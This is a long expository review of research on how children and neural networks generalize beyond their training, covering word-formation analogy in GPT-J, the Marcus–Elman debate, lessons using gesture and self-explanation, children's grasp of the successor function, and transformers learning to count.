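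The researchers gave 200 invented adjectives to GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public, to test whether it would form nouns from them with "-ity" or "-ness". They also fitted two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in that text. One extracted rules, while the other, an analogy model, stored every example and judged new words by their similarity to the stored ones. For "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", which is more common after "-tive". The analogy model chose "-ness" when it counted every occurrence of a word, because it was influenced by similar words such as "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also chose "-ness".

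Both simple models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well on the regular endings. The analogy model agreed with GPT-J 69% of the time on "-ive" and 70% on "-ous", compared with 66% on both for the best version of the rule model. Only the difference on "-ous" was statistically reliable. Word frequency gives stronger evidence for analogy. GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones even when the ending was entirely regular, and a rule that builds the noun afresh each time would not favor common words.

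People seem to use analogy differently from language models. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented words, an analogy model that counted each known word once, however common, matched their choices best. It matched 76% of their choices on the "-ive" words and 64% on the "-ous" words, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J and only 44% and 40% for the larger GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people disregard how often they have heard a word when they draw analogies, whereas word frequency still affects these models.

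More recent studies also find differences between models and people, but they don't settle whether the models use rules. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested small transformers on an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs, in which "poner" (to put) becomes "pongo" and "ponga". The transformers learned the pattern for real verbs. The researchers then gave them two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third, a task that 107 Spanish speakers had done in an earlier experiment. None of the transformers extended the pattern as the speakers had. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested large language models on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of several languages. Accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex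 its grammar is. This would fit the view that the amount of text matters most, but a learner of rules would also benefit from more text.

The best hint that language models learn something like a rule comes from the choice between "a" and "an", which depends only on the next sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that the relevant sound feature lies along a single direction in the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. A rule would need such a feature, but as the paper notes, finding the feature doesn't show that a model uses it to choose the article.

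### Marcus's objection

Analogy works when the new case resembles old ones in relevant ways. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that people also generalize where resemblance doesn't help, and that the neural networks psychologists were then using could not. He defined a network's training space by the features of its inputs. A new input lies inside the space if each of its features had the same value in some training example, and outside it otherwise.

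In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) describes a learner who sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then decide what goes with 1111. People say 1111. A standard network with a separate unit for each digit generally output 1110, because the last digit had always been 0. As with quus, this answer is consistent with every example, so the network made no mathematical mistake, but it didn't generalize as people do.

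The failure follows from how such networks learn. After each example, the training procedure changes the weight of each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit the connection comes from. If the last input unit is always 0, its connections keep their random starting weights. The procedure also adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own error, so learning to copy the first three digits teaches the network nothing about copying the fourth. In another test, Marcus first trained a network to reverse every digit, turning 1110 into 0001, so that the last input unit was often 1. He then trained it to copy numbers, using only numbers ending in 0, and it still failed to copy 1111.

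Marcus and his colleagues also found that seven-month-old infants can learn a pattern of repeated syllables. The infants listened for two minutes to sequences like "ga na ga" and "li ti li", in which the third syllable repeats the first (ABA). The researchers then played sequences of entirely new syllables. The infants looked longer when the pattern changed to ABB, as in "wo fe fe", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe wo". Marcus took this to show that the infants had learned a relation between variables that holds whatever the syllables are.

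He accepted that some networks can represent such a relation. For example, if a single unit encodes the entire number, one connection with a weight of 1 can copy any number. But he claimed that such a network implements a rule, so it can't be used to show that the mind has no rules.

### Elman's reply

Elman answered that "outside the training space" could mean two things. One is that a network meets a kind of feature it has never perceived. He expected networks to fail in that case, since animals do too. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the brain cells that respond to them. Syllables that are new in an experiment aren't new to an infant in this sense, because they consist of sounds she has heard for months. Marcus's networks had a separate unit for each word or digit, so they had no comparable experience.

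The phrase could also mean that a familiar item appears in an unfamiliar role, which Elman thought was the more interesting problem. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 1,000 simple sentences, in which "boy" was often a subject but never an object. For the first 5,000 training steps, the network assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". By 10,000 steps it treated "boy" as a likely continuation, because "boy" had appeared in many of the same places as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". After much more training it stopped predicting "boy" there, as if the word's continued absence had become evidence that it didn't belong.

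Elman also varied the number of different sentences from 20 to 5,000 while keeping the total amount of training the same. Networks trained on more varied sentences learned the grammar better, even though they saw each sentence less often. They improved even on words that occurred no more often in the larger sets. Yuan and colleagues make the same claim about numbers, that what a learner knows about one item comes partly from the others.

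Marcus objected that predicting "boy" stays inside the training space and doesn't require a relation like copying, in which each input has its own output. When he trained Elman's kind of network on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete "a blicket is a ...". He was right on the narrow question, because Elman had shown that networks can extend a familiar category but not that they can learn sameness.

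### Learning sameness from examples

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues agreed with Marcus that the networks he had tested fail, and gave a mathematical argument for why. But they traced the failure to the encoding. If each item has its own unit, a new item uses connections that training never changed. If each item is instead a random list of numbers spread over all the units, training adjusts every connection, and a new item uses those same connections.

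With this encoding, a simple network learned from more than 1,000 examples to classify whether two items were the same, and it was nearly perfect on items that had not appeared in training. A recurrent network also learned the ABA pattern from correct examples alone, as the infants had, but needed tens of thousands of them. On the harder task of deciding whether two pairs show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"), networks that started from scratch needed more than 20,000 examples. When Geiger and colleagues built the network out of copies of one already trained on simple sameness, it did better than chance with no further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. They chose how to combine the copies, however, so the network did not learn that part.

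The success doesn't extend to every kind of input. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) cites several studies in which networks did badly at judging whether shapes in a picture were the same. Still, networks can now recognize sameness among arbitrary items, as people can. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from arbitrary pieces of text, then asked it to complete a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time.

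They also examined how the model did this. Some of its early components mark each item's role, A or B, whatever the item is. Later components predict the next role, and still later ones retrieve the item that currently fills it. This is close to what Marcus meant by an operation on variables, though nobody had built it into the model.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. To test whether a network had such a mechanism, they changed its internal signal for one item's role from A to B, or the reverse, and measured how often its answer switched to fit the other pattern. Frequent switching means the network relies on roles.

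| What the researchers varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: near 0% switched | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different items | 100: 5% | 500: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 items | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The networks with 100 items and two patterns still answered new examples correctly, so their scores on a familiar kind of test would not have shown the difference. With much longer training, they developed the mechanism too. Li and Webb then removed several transformer features that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the mechanism still appeared, even in a plain network with none of the transformer's special components.

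In another experiment, some items appeared only as A in training and others only as B, and the researchers swapped these roles in the test. When every item had a fixed role in training, networks trained on few items failed the test, but those trained on many passed. Every item was familiar from training, so this test is closer to Elman's with "boy" than to Marcus's with an untrained digit.

These results support the view that varied examples can be enough, at least for sameness and for learners that get very many examples. They also weaken the idea that such learners don't use rules, because varied examples produced something in these networks that works much like a rule.

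## The view that far generalization depends on teaching

The transformers that learned sameness from examples needed thousands of them, but children get far fewer examples of most things they learn at school. Some psychologists therefore think a child seldom generalizes far beyond the cases she has practised unless someone chooses cases for her to compare, directs her attention to the part that matters, or explains why a method works.

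Measuring with a ruler is a good example. Many children can measure a crayon that starts at 0 but go wrong if it starts at 2. Some read off the number at the crayon's far end, and others count the lines on the ruler instead of the spaces between them. *Unlocking the Power of Gesture* (Congdon and Levine, 2023) reports that only 29% of fourth-graders in an international assessment answered a question like this correctly. Teachers introduce rulers years earlier, but as long as every object starts at 0, reading off the end number gives the same answer as counting the spaces, so more practice of that kind can't reveal that mistake. Congdon and Levine add that units of length emerged slowly in human history, which makes a child less likely to work them out alone.

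Equations with numbers on both sides cause similar trouble. Most third- and fourth-graders can't solve 5 + 4 + 6 = __ + 6, and many write 21, the sum of all four numbers, because they think the equals sign means "find the total." But in 1999 Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Martha Alibali gave some fourth- and fifth-graders a short lesson that taught only the principle that the two sides stand for the same quantity, and most of these children then came up with correct procedures themselves.

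Nam and McClelland's *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* cites research in which people from societies with formal schooling were better at telling which features mattered when they classified new things.

The view can't explain every case, since seven-month-olds learn the ABA pattern and four-year-olds form the plural of "wug" without being taught to. *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2024) suggests that built-in learning systems may be enough for abilities that nearly everyone acquires, such as understanding language, while reasoning that requires several abstract relations at once may depend partly on schooling.

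### Comparing two cases

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed structure mapping, an account of how comparison produces general knowledge. Suppose a child knows that a bird lives in a nest and a dog lives in a doghouse. She first aligns the two cases, matching the bird with the dog and the nest with the doghouse. The members of each pair look different, but they play the same role in the relation "lives in". She then drops whatever the cases don't share, such as feathers, twigs and barking, and is left with the idea of an animal and its shelter. When she meets a rabbit, she can apply the same relation and look for where it lives.

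Two cases usually share more than one relation, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. Gentner proposed that people prefer relations that form a connected system. When people compare the atom to the solar system, for example, they keep the idea that the sun attracts the planets and so makes them orbit it. They drop the sun's heat, which has no part in that explanation. The "wild analogy" in Carey's account of counting is the same kind of alignment, between the order of the number words and the order of sets by size.

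The theory also explains why children often fail to use what they know. They have to notice a relation before they can apply it to a new case, and other features may be easier to notice. Bobrowicz and Thibaut (2023), in *The Development of Flexible Problem Solving*, describe a task in which children saw a bird and a nest, then a dog, and had to choose between a doghouse, a bone, an apple and a guitar. Colour didn't help in finding the answer, so when the pictures were in colour, the children's success depended on whether colour was the most noticeable link between the bird and the nest. Bobrowicz and Thibaut compare a child misled by colour to someone who opened a door with a yellow key and later reaches for another yellow key, although a blue one has the right cuts.

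If surface features hide the relation, comparing two cases that look different should help children notice it. In 2010 Stella Christie and Gentner tested this with three- and four-year-olds, using made-up nouns for arrangements of animals. Children who saw one arrangement tended to extend its name to pictures containing the same animal. Children who compared two arrangements more often chose a picture with new animals in the same arrangement. A single comparison therefore reduced the tendency, seen with "dax", to extend a new noun by appearance.

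Congdon and Levine tested a related idea with rulers. They taught 100 first-graders, in four groups of 25, to count the spaces under an object. One group laid small plastic chips along the ruler, and another marked each space with a gesture, pinching thumb and forefinger together. The other two groups did both, in opposite orders, so that they could connect two ways of representing a unit. The chips-only group and the gesture-then-chips group improved most on the taught task. After the researchers adjusted for how much the children had learned at first, the gesture-then-chips group did better than the other three groups on a transfer task.

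The group that used the chips first had the same two representations to compare but did less well, so comparison alone can't explain the result. Congdon and Levine suggest that children first puzzle over an unfamiliar gesture and then learn its meaning from the chips.

### Moving tiles or making gestures

The best-known experiment on gesture and generalization used equations. Miriam Novack and colleagues (2014) worked with 90 third-graders, according to the University of Chicago's *Gesturing with hands is a powerful tool for children’s math learning*. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024), in *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, describe the design. The experimenter wrote problems such as 5 + 4 + 6 = __ + 6 on a whiteboard and placed a magnetic number tile over each number. All the children learned to say that they wanted to make the two sides equal, and each group learned a different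 hand movement to go with the words:

- The action group picked up the 5 and the 4 and held them over the blank.
- The concrete-gesture group mimed the same movement without touching the tiles.
- The abstract-gesture group pointed at the 5 and the 4 with two fingers in a V, then pointed at the blank.

All three groups learned to solve problems of this form, and the researchers then gave them new forms. In 5 + 4 + 6 = 5 + __, the child has to add the last two numbers on the left instead of the first two. In 5 + 4 + 6 = __ + 3, no number appears on both sides, so adding any two numbers on the left gives the wrong answer. Only the gesture groups generalized to the new forms. Novack and colleagues proposed that moving the tiles made children fixate on those particular objects. A gesture leaves out the details of the objects, so it can represent the idea of grouping numbers in any equation.

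Fischer, Sixtus and Göbel (2015), in *A pointer about grasping numbers*, offer the less interesting explanation that the action group may have failed on new problems because the lesson was confusing. When a child puts the 2 and the 9 from 2 + 9 + 4 into the blank, the board reads 2 + 9 + 4 = 29 + 4, which is false. They also note that miming did little better than moving the tiles when no number appeared on both sides. The number of children was small too. When they converted one set of percentages back into counts, 12 children had benefited from miming and 10 from pointing.

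*The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math* (Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, similar experiment by several of the original researchers. They taught 71 third- and fourth-graders, none of whom had solved any of the problems beforehand, either to move the tiles or to make the V-shaped gesture. The tests mixed problems of the taught form with problems of new forms.

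| Time of test | Correct after moving tiles | Correct after gesturing |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the lesson | 47% | 53% |
| Next day | 49% | 54% |
| Four weeks later | 42% | 63% |

The gesture group kept improving after the lesson, while the action group did not. But gesture did not clearly improve transfer to new forms of problem. The two groups together solved 70% of the problems in the taught form and only about 42% of those in new forms, and this gap was not reliably smaller for the gesture group. There is weak evidence for gesture in the children's mistakes. On new forms, the action group was more likely to add the first two numbers even where this was wrong, as it had done in the lesson, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Every child made hand movements, so the experiment can't show how much they would have learned from the words alone.

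Other experiments have included that comparison. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow report one in which children learned most when the teacher explained one correct strategy in speech while showing a different one in gesture. Children who heard both strategies in speech made very little progress. In another experiment, children who saw the gesture while hearing the words did better on new forms four weeks later than children who saw it after the words. These results are fair evidence that gesture helps children remember and extend what they learn from a lesson, but it may not work equally well for everyone. In an earlier ruler study, children who read off the end number learned well from the chips but struggled with the gesture, perhaps because they didn't understand what it represented.

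### Asking children to explain

A teacher can also ask a child to explain why an answer is correct. Psychologists call this self-explanation. Repeating the steps doesn't explain why 9 belongs in 5 + 4 + 6 = __ + 6, because the steps don't include the requirement that the two sides match. The child must find a reason, and that reason may apply to equations where the steps would fail.

Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to explain and learners who were not, across many ages and subjects. The prompted learners scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher on average, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the top 30%. In a meta-analysis limited to mathematics, Rittle-Johnson, Abbie Loehr and Kelley Durkin (2017) found small to moderate benefits for procedures, concepts and transfer to new problems. These benefits appeared on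 tests given immediately after the lesson, but there was much less evidence that they last or that they occur in ordinary classrooms. Prompts worked better when learners also had help producing good explanations, which suggests that the benefit comes only partly from being made to explain.

Teachers can also supply the explanation themselves. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* reports six laboratory experiments on feedback. Across them, people who received the correct answer with an explanation learned and transferred the concepts better than people who received only the answer.

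### One explained puzzle

Nam and McClelland studied how far adults can generalize from a single explained example. They used a puzzle based on Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The solver has to find the digit that belongs in one marked cell of a row or column. If every other empty cell in the marked cell's row shares a column or box with a 1, the 1 must go in the marked cell.

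The researchers screened out people who knew Sudoku, leaving 271 American adults. A tutorial walked each participant through one puzzle, explaining every step without stating a general rule. Participants then did 25 practice puzzles with the same marked cell and the same small set of possible answers, and received an explanation whenever they made a mistake. The final 64 puzzles varied the digits, the position of the marked cell, and whether the solver had to examine a row or a column.

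Only 88 people, about a third, learned to solve the practice puzzles reliably. Most of the others ended up guessing between the two digits that appeared most often, and were right half the time. The researchers estimate that more than half of the successful learners had a working method by the third practice puzzle, and 94% had one by the tenth.

They also generalized well. New digits did not detectably change their accuracy or speed. Switching from rows to columns slowed them at first, from about 20 seconds a puzzle to about 24, but this slowdown nearly disappeared with practice. Most of them could also describe a valid method. Those who gave a clear description scored 95% on the final puzzles, against 92% for those whose descriptions were vague, although they had done worse during practice.

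Education predicted success. Of nine mathematics courses, only high-school algebra and geometry were independently associated with higher scores. Forty people had taken neither course, and none of them was among the 88 who succeeded. Nam and McClelland think schooling may help people reason about several relations at once, which would help them learn from an explanation. But people who find such reasoning easy are also more likely to take algebra, and the two courses accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores. Everyone received the same tutorial, so the experiment can't show how many people would have found the method without one.

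Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It needed about 100,000 presentations, drawn from 300 puzzles. It handled changes of position perfectly, because its design treats all positions alike. But it failed completely when the answer was a digit that had not played that role in training. The network learned only from right answers, however, and could not use the explanations that the people received.

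### Teaching a network

Networks that process language can learn from more than right answers. Training on worked solutions is the closest equivalent to a teacher's demonstration. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same mid-sized language model to solve mathematics problems. After training on worked solutions from the company's much larger model R1, it solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school competition. After reinforcement learning on its own attempts, it solved 47%. R1 had itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, so the smaller model was learning methods that R1 had discovered through practice.

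Researchers have also trained networks on explanations. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues rewarded simulated agents for choosing the odd one out of several objects. In one experiment, the right object always differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict a short explanation that mentioned only one of the features. When the researchers later separated the features, these agents mostly chose by the feature in their explanations. An explanation can therefore lead a network to favor one rule among several that fit the examples equally well, which more examples of the same kind cannot do.

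Explanations don't always have such a large effect. In another 2022 study, Lampinen and colleagues added explanations to the worked examples in language models' prompts. This helped the largest models somewhat but not the smaller ones. Nam and McClelland reviewed this research in 2024 and called its successes modest.

For neural networks, the counterpart to comparing cases is training on examples chosen to differ in a particular way. Felix Hill and colleagues (2019) trained networks to complete visual analogies, such as applying a pattern in the number of shapes to the colour of lines. The networks did better with unfamiliar content when the wrong options in training looked plausible and could be ruled out only by the relation. This fits Gentner's theory, since these examples gave the networks little to use except the relation. Gesture has no close counterpart in models that process only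 text.

### Whether teaching narrows what learners try

Teaching may also discourage learners from looking further. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy that could do several things, such as squeak and light up. Children who saw an adult deliberately demonstrate the squeaker explored less and discovered fewer of the other functions than children who had no such lesson. The researchers argue that it was sensible for the children to infer that there was nothing else to find, because a knowledgeable teacher would probably have shown them anything else worth knowing. But the same reasoning could lead a child to suppose that the method she has learned is the only one, or that it always applies.

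The equation lessons had some of this effect. Immediately after learning to move the tiles, children in Kersey and colleagues' study made many mistakes on new forms, more than half of them from adding the first two numbers. The gesture group made this mistake less often, but it still accounted for more than a third of their errors. General lessons can also mislead children. *Positive and negative transfer in analogical problem solving by 6-year-old children* reports that training in an abstract principle greatly improved six-year-olds' ability to apply it to new problems, but not to tell when a problem needed a different principle. The children also transferred some solutions without that training, even between problems that looked quite different, which counts against the strongest form of the teaching view.

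A similar problem occurs in language models. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game where it had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Further training on correct solutions reduced the model's accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15%. But reinforcement learning worked only after some training on solutions had taught the model to answer in the required form.

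Defenders of teaching reply that children who explore freely often never find the general method. David Klahr and Milena Nigam (2004) compared two ways for third- and fourth-graders to learn to design fair experiments, in which only one thing changes at a time. Of the children who received direct instruction, 77% mastered the method, compared with 23% of those who explored the same equipment without instruction. When the children later judged other pupils' science projects, those who had mastered the method did equally well whether they had been taught it or discovered it.

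The narrowing in the equation lessons also faded with time. Four weeks after the lesson, adding the first two numbers accounted for only about a third of the tile group's mistakes on new forms, and about a quarter of the gesture group's. Every problem in that lesson had the same form, so adding the first two numbers had always worked. A teacher could have shown the children that it doesn't always work by including just one problem of another form.

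## Counting past the practised numbers, in children and networks

Nobody tells a child what comes after every number, so counting is a good test of how far children get on their own. A four-year-old who can hand over six toys on request has a procedure that works for any set within her count list. According to Carey's bootstrapping account, she has also inferred that each number word means one more than the word before it. If so, she should immediately apply that rule to every number she can say.

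### The Unit Task

Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Carey (2008) designed the Unit Task to check this. As Schneider and colleagues describe it, an experimenter puts four or five things in a box and says, for example, "There are 4 frogs in the box." She adds one or two more and asks, "Are there 5 or 6 frogs in the box now?" The child can't count the frogs because the child can't see into the box.

Children who understood the cardinal principle answered correctly about 66% of the time, while the others did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. This supported Carey's account, because only the children who understood counting seemed to have the rule. But 66% is low for a group that has a rule. A group would average about that if a third of its children always answered correctly and the rest guessed, and many of the children who understood the principle did seem to fail completely. In later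 studies, children who succeeded with four or five things often failed with 13, although they could count much higher.

### Knowing some numbers without the rule

Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021), in *Starting small*, tested whether success on the Unit Task depends on understanding counting or only on knowing the particular numbers. Across two experiments with 149 children between the ages of two and four, the experimenter put one to five fish in a bowl, told the child how many there were, and added one more.

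In the first experiment, children who did not yet understand counting chose the right answer 70% of the time when they knew the starting number, and 50% of the time when they didn't. Children who had recently understood counting also scored 70% overall, but they were guessing when the bowl started with five fish. In the second experiment, they were guessing when it started with either four or five. Both groups seemed to have item-based knowledge, meaning they knew particular familiar cases but not yet a rule for all of them.

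The second experiment also included questions like "Two, what comes next?" The children who did not yet understand counting answered only 30% of these correctly. Three-knowers could often tell that one fish joining two makes three, but they usually couldn't say which word follows "two", so they probably didn't find their answer by moving one word along the list. The researchers suggest that these children picture two fish, add one and name the result. The gap between the tasks is unlikely to exist only because producing a word is harder than choosing between two words, since the children who understood counting did about equally well on both.

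Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) point out another weakness of the Unit Task in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*. A three-knower may choose "three" over "four" just because she understands "three" but not "four". They therefore asked 40 three- and four-year-olds to feed wooden blocks to a small bin with googly eyes. In one version, the children put the blocks on a plate, where they could see the whole set. In the other, they took blocks from a bag one at a time and dropped them through the bin's lid, so they had to build up each number by adding one to a set they couldn't see.

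Nineteen of the children did not yet understand counting, but all but one of these could build hidden sets as large as the visible sets they could build. Wege and colleagues conclude that children know how the first few numbers are built from ones before they understand how counting works. In Carey's account, children notice this relation while working out what counting does, so the finding would place part of that process earlier and make the final leap smaller. The leap would still be necessary, because these children could not go beyond three or four.

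The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. One-year-olds can already keep track of three hidden objects, so a child might track the blocks and name the result without thinking about how "two" relates to "three".

Three of the 21 children who understood counting could put six blocks on the plate but managed only up to four when the set was hidden. One of them counted aloud "one, two, three, four, five…five, six" and gave seven. That looks more like losing her place than misunderstanding what six means.

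### When the rule covers every number

In *To infinity and beyond*, Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016) tested 100 children aged four to seven. The children did not succeed on the Unit Task with the largest numbers they could count to until about age five and a half, when they also began to say that numbers never end. By then they had been counting accurately for about two years. Cheung and colleagues conclude that children discover the successor function too late for it to explain how they come to understand counting.

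Carey's defenders can reply that the Unit Task makes children start in the middle of their count list. Children first learn the list as an unbroken chain, so they may have trouble entering it at 24. They could believe that the next word means one more but be unable to find that word. This is a reasonable explanation for failures with large numbers. It works less well for the children in *Starting small* who failed with the numbers four and five, since they often knew the next word. At most, the reply defends the claim that children make the inference early but can't yet use it reliably.

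If children don't get the general rule when they first understand counting, they must get it from something later. One possibility is arithmetic, since a child who has learned 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4 might notice the pattern. *What counts?* (2021) reports a study of this idea with 136 children aged three and a half to six. Children who knew more "+1" sums did better on the successor function, as the idea predicts. But even children with a secure grasp of the successor function struggled with the sums, so they probably hadn't learned the function by generalizing from sums. Some children evidently know that adding one thing to a set means moving one word along the list, but don't connect this with "+1".

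### Counting in five languages

The grammar of number words is another possible source. Children tend to get stuck at 29 or 39, which suggests that they count by rule within each decade. Schneider and colleagues tested whether this rule helps with the successor function by comparing children aged three and a half to six and a half who were learning Cantonese, Slovenian, English, Gujarati or Hindi. Number words are most regular in Cantonese and least regular in Gujarati and Hindi.

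The children first counted as high as they could. When a child stopped or made a mistake, the experimenter supplied the next number and let her continue. If two children both stop at 29, hearing "thirty" doesn't help the one who has only memorized the list that far, but it lets the one who knows how to continue count to 39. The researchers recorded which children could count at least two decades past a mistake with only a few prompts. The Unit Task used numbers up to 271, well beyond where the counting test ended.

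| Language | Average age | Average count before a mistake | Got two decades past a mistake | Unit Task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | 5.2 | 73 | 51% | 63% |
| English (US) | 4.8 | 41 | 38% | 59% |
| Slovenian | 5.2 | 27 | 26% | 55% |
| Gujarati | 5.7 | 27 | 14% | 45% |
| Hindi | 5.6 | 24 | 9% | 40% |

The last two Unit Task scores are below 50% because many children gave an answer that was neither of the two choices when the numbers were above 100.

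Regular number words seem to help, but so does practice. Slovenian is more regular than English, yet the Slovenian children did worse, probably because they hear less counting before they start school. After the researchers accounted for age, memory and how high each child could count, the American children did better on the Unit Task than the Cantonese speakers. The best evidence that regularity helps comes from a group of Indian children at English-language schools in the same city as the Hindi and Gujarati speakers. Forty percent could get two decades past a mistake, although English was their second language. Their families may have differed in other ways, but teachers at all the schools reported spending similar amounts of time on counting.

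The comparison within each language is better evidence about the origin of the successor function, because children with the same language and similar schools still differ in how well they know the pattern. In every language except Gujarati, children who knew the count list better scored higher on the Unit Task. Only 11 of the 80 Gujarati speakers could count two decades past a mistake, so a link would have been hard to detect in that group. Across languages, the best predictor of Unit Task performance was whether a child could name the next number from an arbitrary starting point. American children who could count past 80 without a mistake got 89% of the Unit Task right.

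These are correlations, and a child who hears a lot of talk about numbers might learn the pattern and the successor function separately. In a study of four- and five-year-olds, Junyi Chu and colleagues (2020) found that children who had a rule for producing number words were more likely to believe that numbers never end, but found no direct link between having such a rule and knowing the successor function. So grammar may better explain why children think there is always another number word than how they know that the next word means one more. Carey's analogy with small sets is still a plausible source of that knowledge, but the evidence suggests that children take years to extend it to the whole list.

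### What comes after blicky-seven

In most tests of counting, a child who knows what follows 57 may have worked it out or may remember it. Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, removed this ambiguity by inventing number words. They told 86 children aged between three and six that in the Mobi language people count "five, six, seven, eight, nine, mobi". In the Blicky language, "blicky" came after "nineteen". They then asked questions such as "Blicky-seven, what comes next?"

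The children gave the right answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for ordinary English numbers. More than half of them could not count to 20, so many were using the pattern before they had learned much of the list. The test is out-of-distribution, and the result is good evidence that preschoolers have a rule for number words. But the rule can be very simple, because the question already contains "blicky" and the child only has to keep that word and replace "seven" with "eight".

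The children did much worse when the question gave them less to copy. Many could not say what follows "blicky" alone, where they had to start the pattern themselves. When they got only the last part of a number wrong, they had usually repeated the number in the question. When they got only the decade wrong, they had often left it out, answering "four" for the number after "blicky-three".

The children also did better within the range they could count to with help. With English numbers, they were right 78% of the time within that range and 30% of the time beyond it. With invented numbers, they were right 58% and 27% of the time. A fully general rule would work equally well in both ranges. Sullivan and colleagues didn't ask what the new numbers meant, so a child could answer every question correctly without knowing that blicky-eight is one more than blicky-seven.

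### Transformers that learn to count to 50

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) takes its definition of counting from this research on children. Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to count up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. Each number was a single symbol, so the networks could not build "51" from a 5 and a 1. They tried four versions of the training.

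- **Vanilla.** The network reads a row of identical symbols, such as "a a a a", and outputs the running count, "1 2 3 4". The rows have 50 symbols in training and 100 in the test. The training gives the network no reason ever to output "51".
- **Succession.** The network also learns to recite the list from 1 to 100. It now has the number words it needs, but it has still never counted more than 50 symbols.
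- **Helper token.** The network also counts rows of a second symbol, "b", up to 100. The test is whether it can then count "a" past 50, much as someone who has counted 100 bananas should be able to count 100 apples.
- **Shifted start.** Each row begins with a number, and the network counts on from there. After 60, for example, three symbols should produce 61, 62 and 63. The answers go up to 100, but no training row has more than 50 symbols to count.

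The shifted start is the closest to the task a child faces in Carey's account. The network is trained on every step from one number to the next but has to extend the link between numbers and amounts by itself. Chang and Bisk also numbered the positions in each row from a random starting point, so that the network would not fail merely because it had never received the signal for position 51.

The table shows the accuracy of four-layer networks on counts from 51 to 100. Each figure is the best of five training runs, except in the last column. The position embeddings mark a symbol's place in different ways. Some add a fixed wave pattern or a learned signal for each position, while a scalar embedding uses a single number. A rotary embedding adjusts how strongly two symbols interact based on the distance between them.

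| Position embedding | Succession | Helper token | Shifted start | Shifted start, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 46% | 39% |
| Waves | 0% | 72% | 49% | 37% |
| Learned | 0% | 69% | 52% | 27% |
| Rotary | 0% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Scalar | 0% | 99.8% | 84% | 31% |

The succession networks resemble two-year-olds who can recite number words but grab a handful when asked for five. Reciting the list perfectly didn't help the networks count. The helper token made the task much easier, but it let the networks train on large amounts, so they only had to transfer what they had learned from one symbol to another.

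With the shifted start, only the rotary embedding gave reliable results, and even its accuracy fell as the test rows grew longer. A rotary network trained on rows of 50 scored 99% on rows of up to 100, but 22% on rows of up to 200. One trained on rows of 25 scored 84% on rows of up to 50 and 11% on rows of up to 200. If the network had learned to add one for each symbol, its accuracy would not depend on row length in this way. Chang and Bisk know of no general method it could have been using.

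The rotary embedding did worse on another task, in which the count started over after every ten symbols, like the last digit of a car's mileage counter. The networks with waves or learned signals were perfect on long rows, while the rotary network could not learn even the training examples. These were small networks trained only on counting exercises, but they show that a transformer's success beyond its training range can depend on a design choice unrelated to the training examples.

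### Why older recurrent networks succeed

By contrast, a plain recurrent network (a 1990 design) and an LSTM (a recurrent design from 1997) both scored 100% on the helper-token and shifted-start tests with a single layer.

The reason is that a recurrent network applies the same update to its running summary after every symbol. If the update turns a summary that stands for 60 into one that stands for 61, it can do so whether the count reaches 60 at the tenth symbol or the sixtieth. The shifted start trains these updates up to 100. In a transformer, a later symbol can build on a finished result for an earlier one only in the next layer. A transformer with four layers can't take 60 steps in sequence, so it has to find the count by another method, which may depend on the length of the row.

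The recurrent networks therefore succeed partly because repeating a step is built into their design. The researchers' examples supplied the number words and their order. The recursive counting program of Piantadosi and colleagues has a similar advantage because it also applies one operation repeatedly, but the learner in their model has to choose a recursive program over simpler ones.

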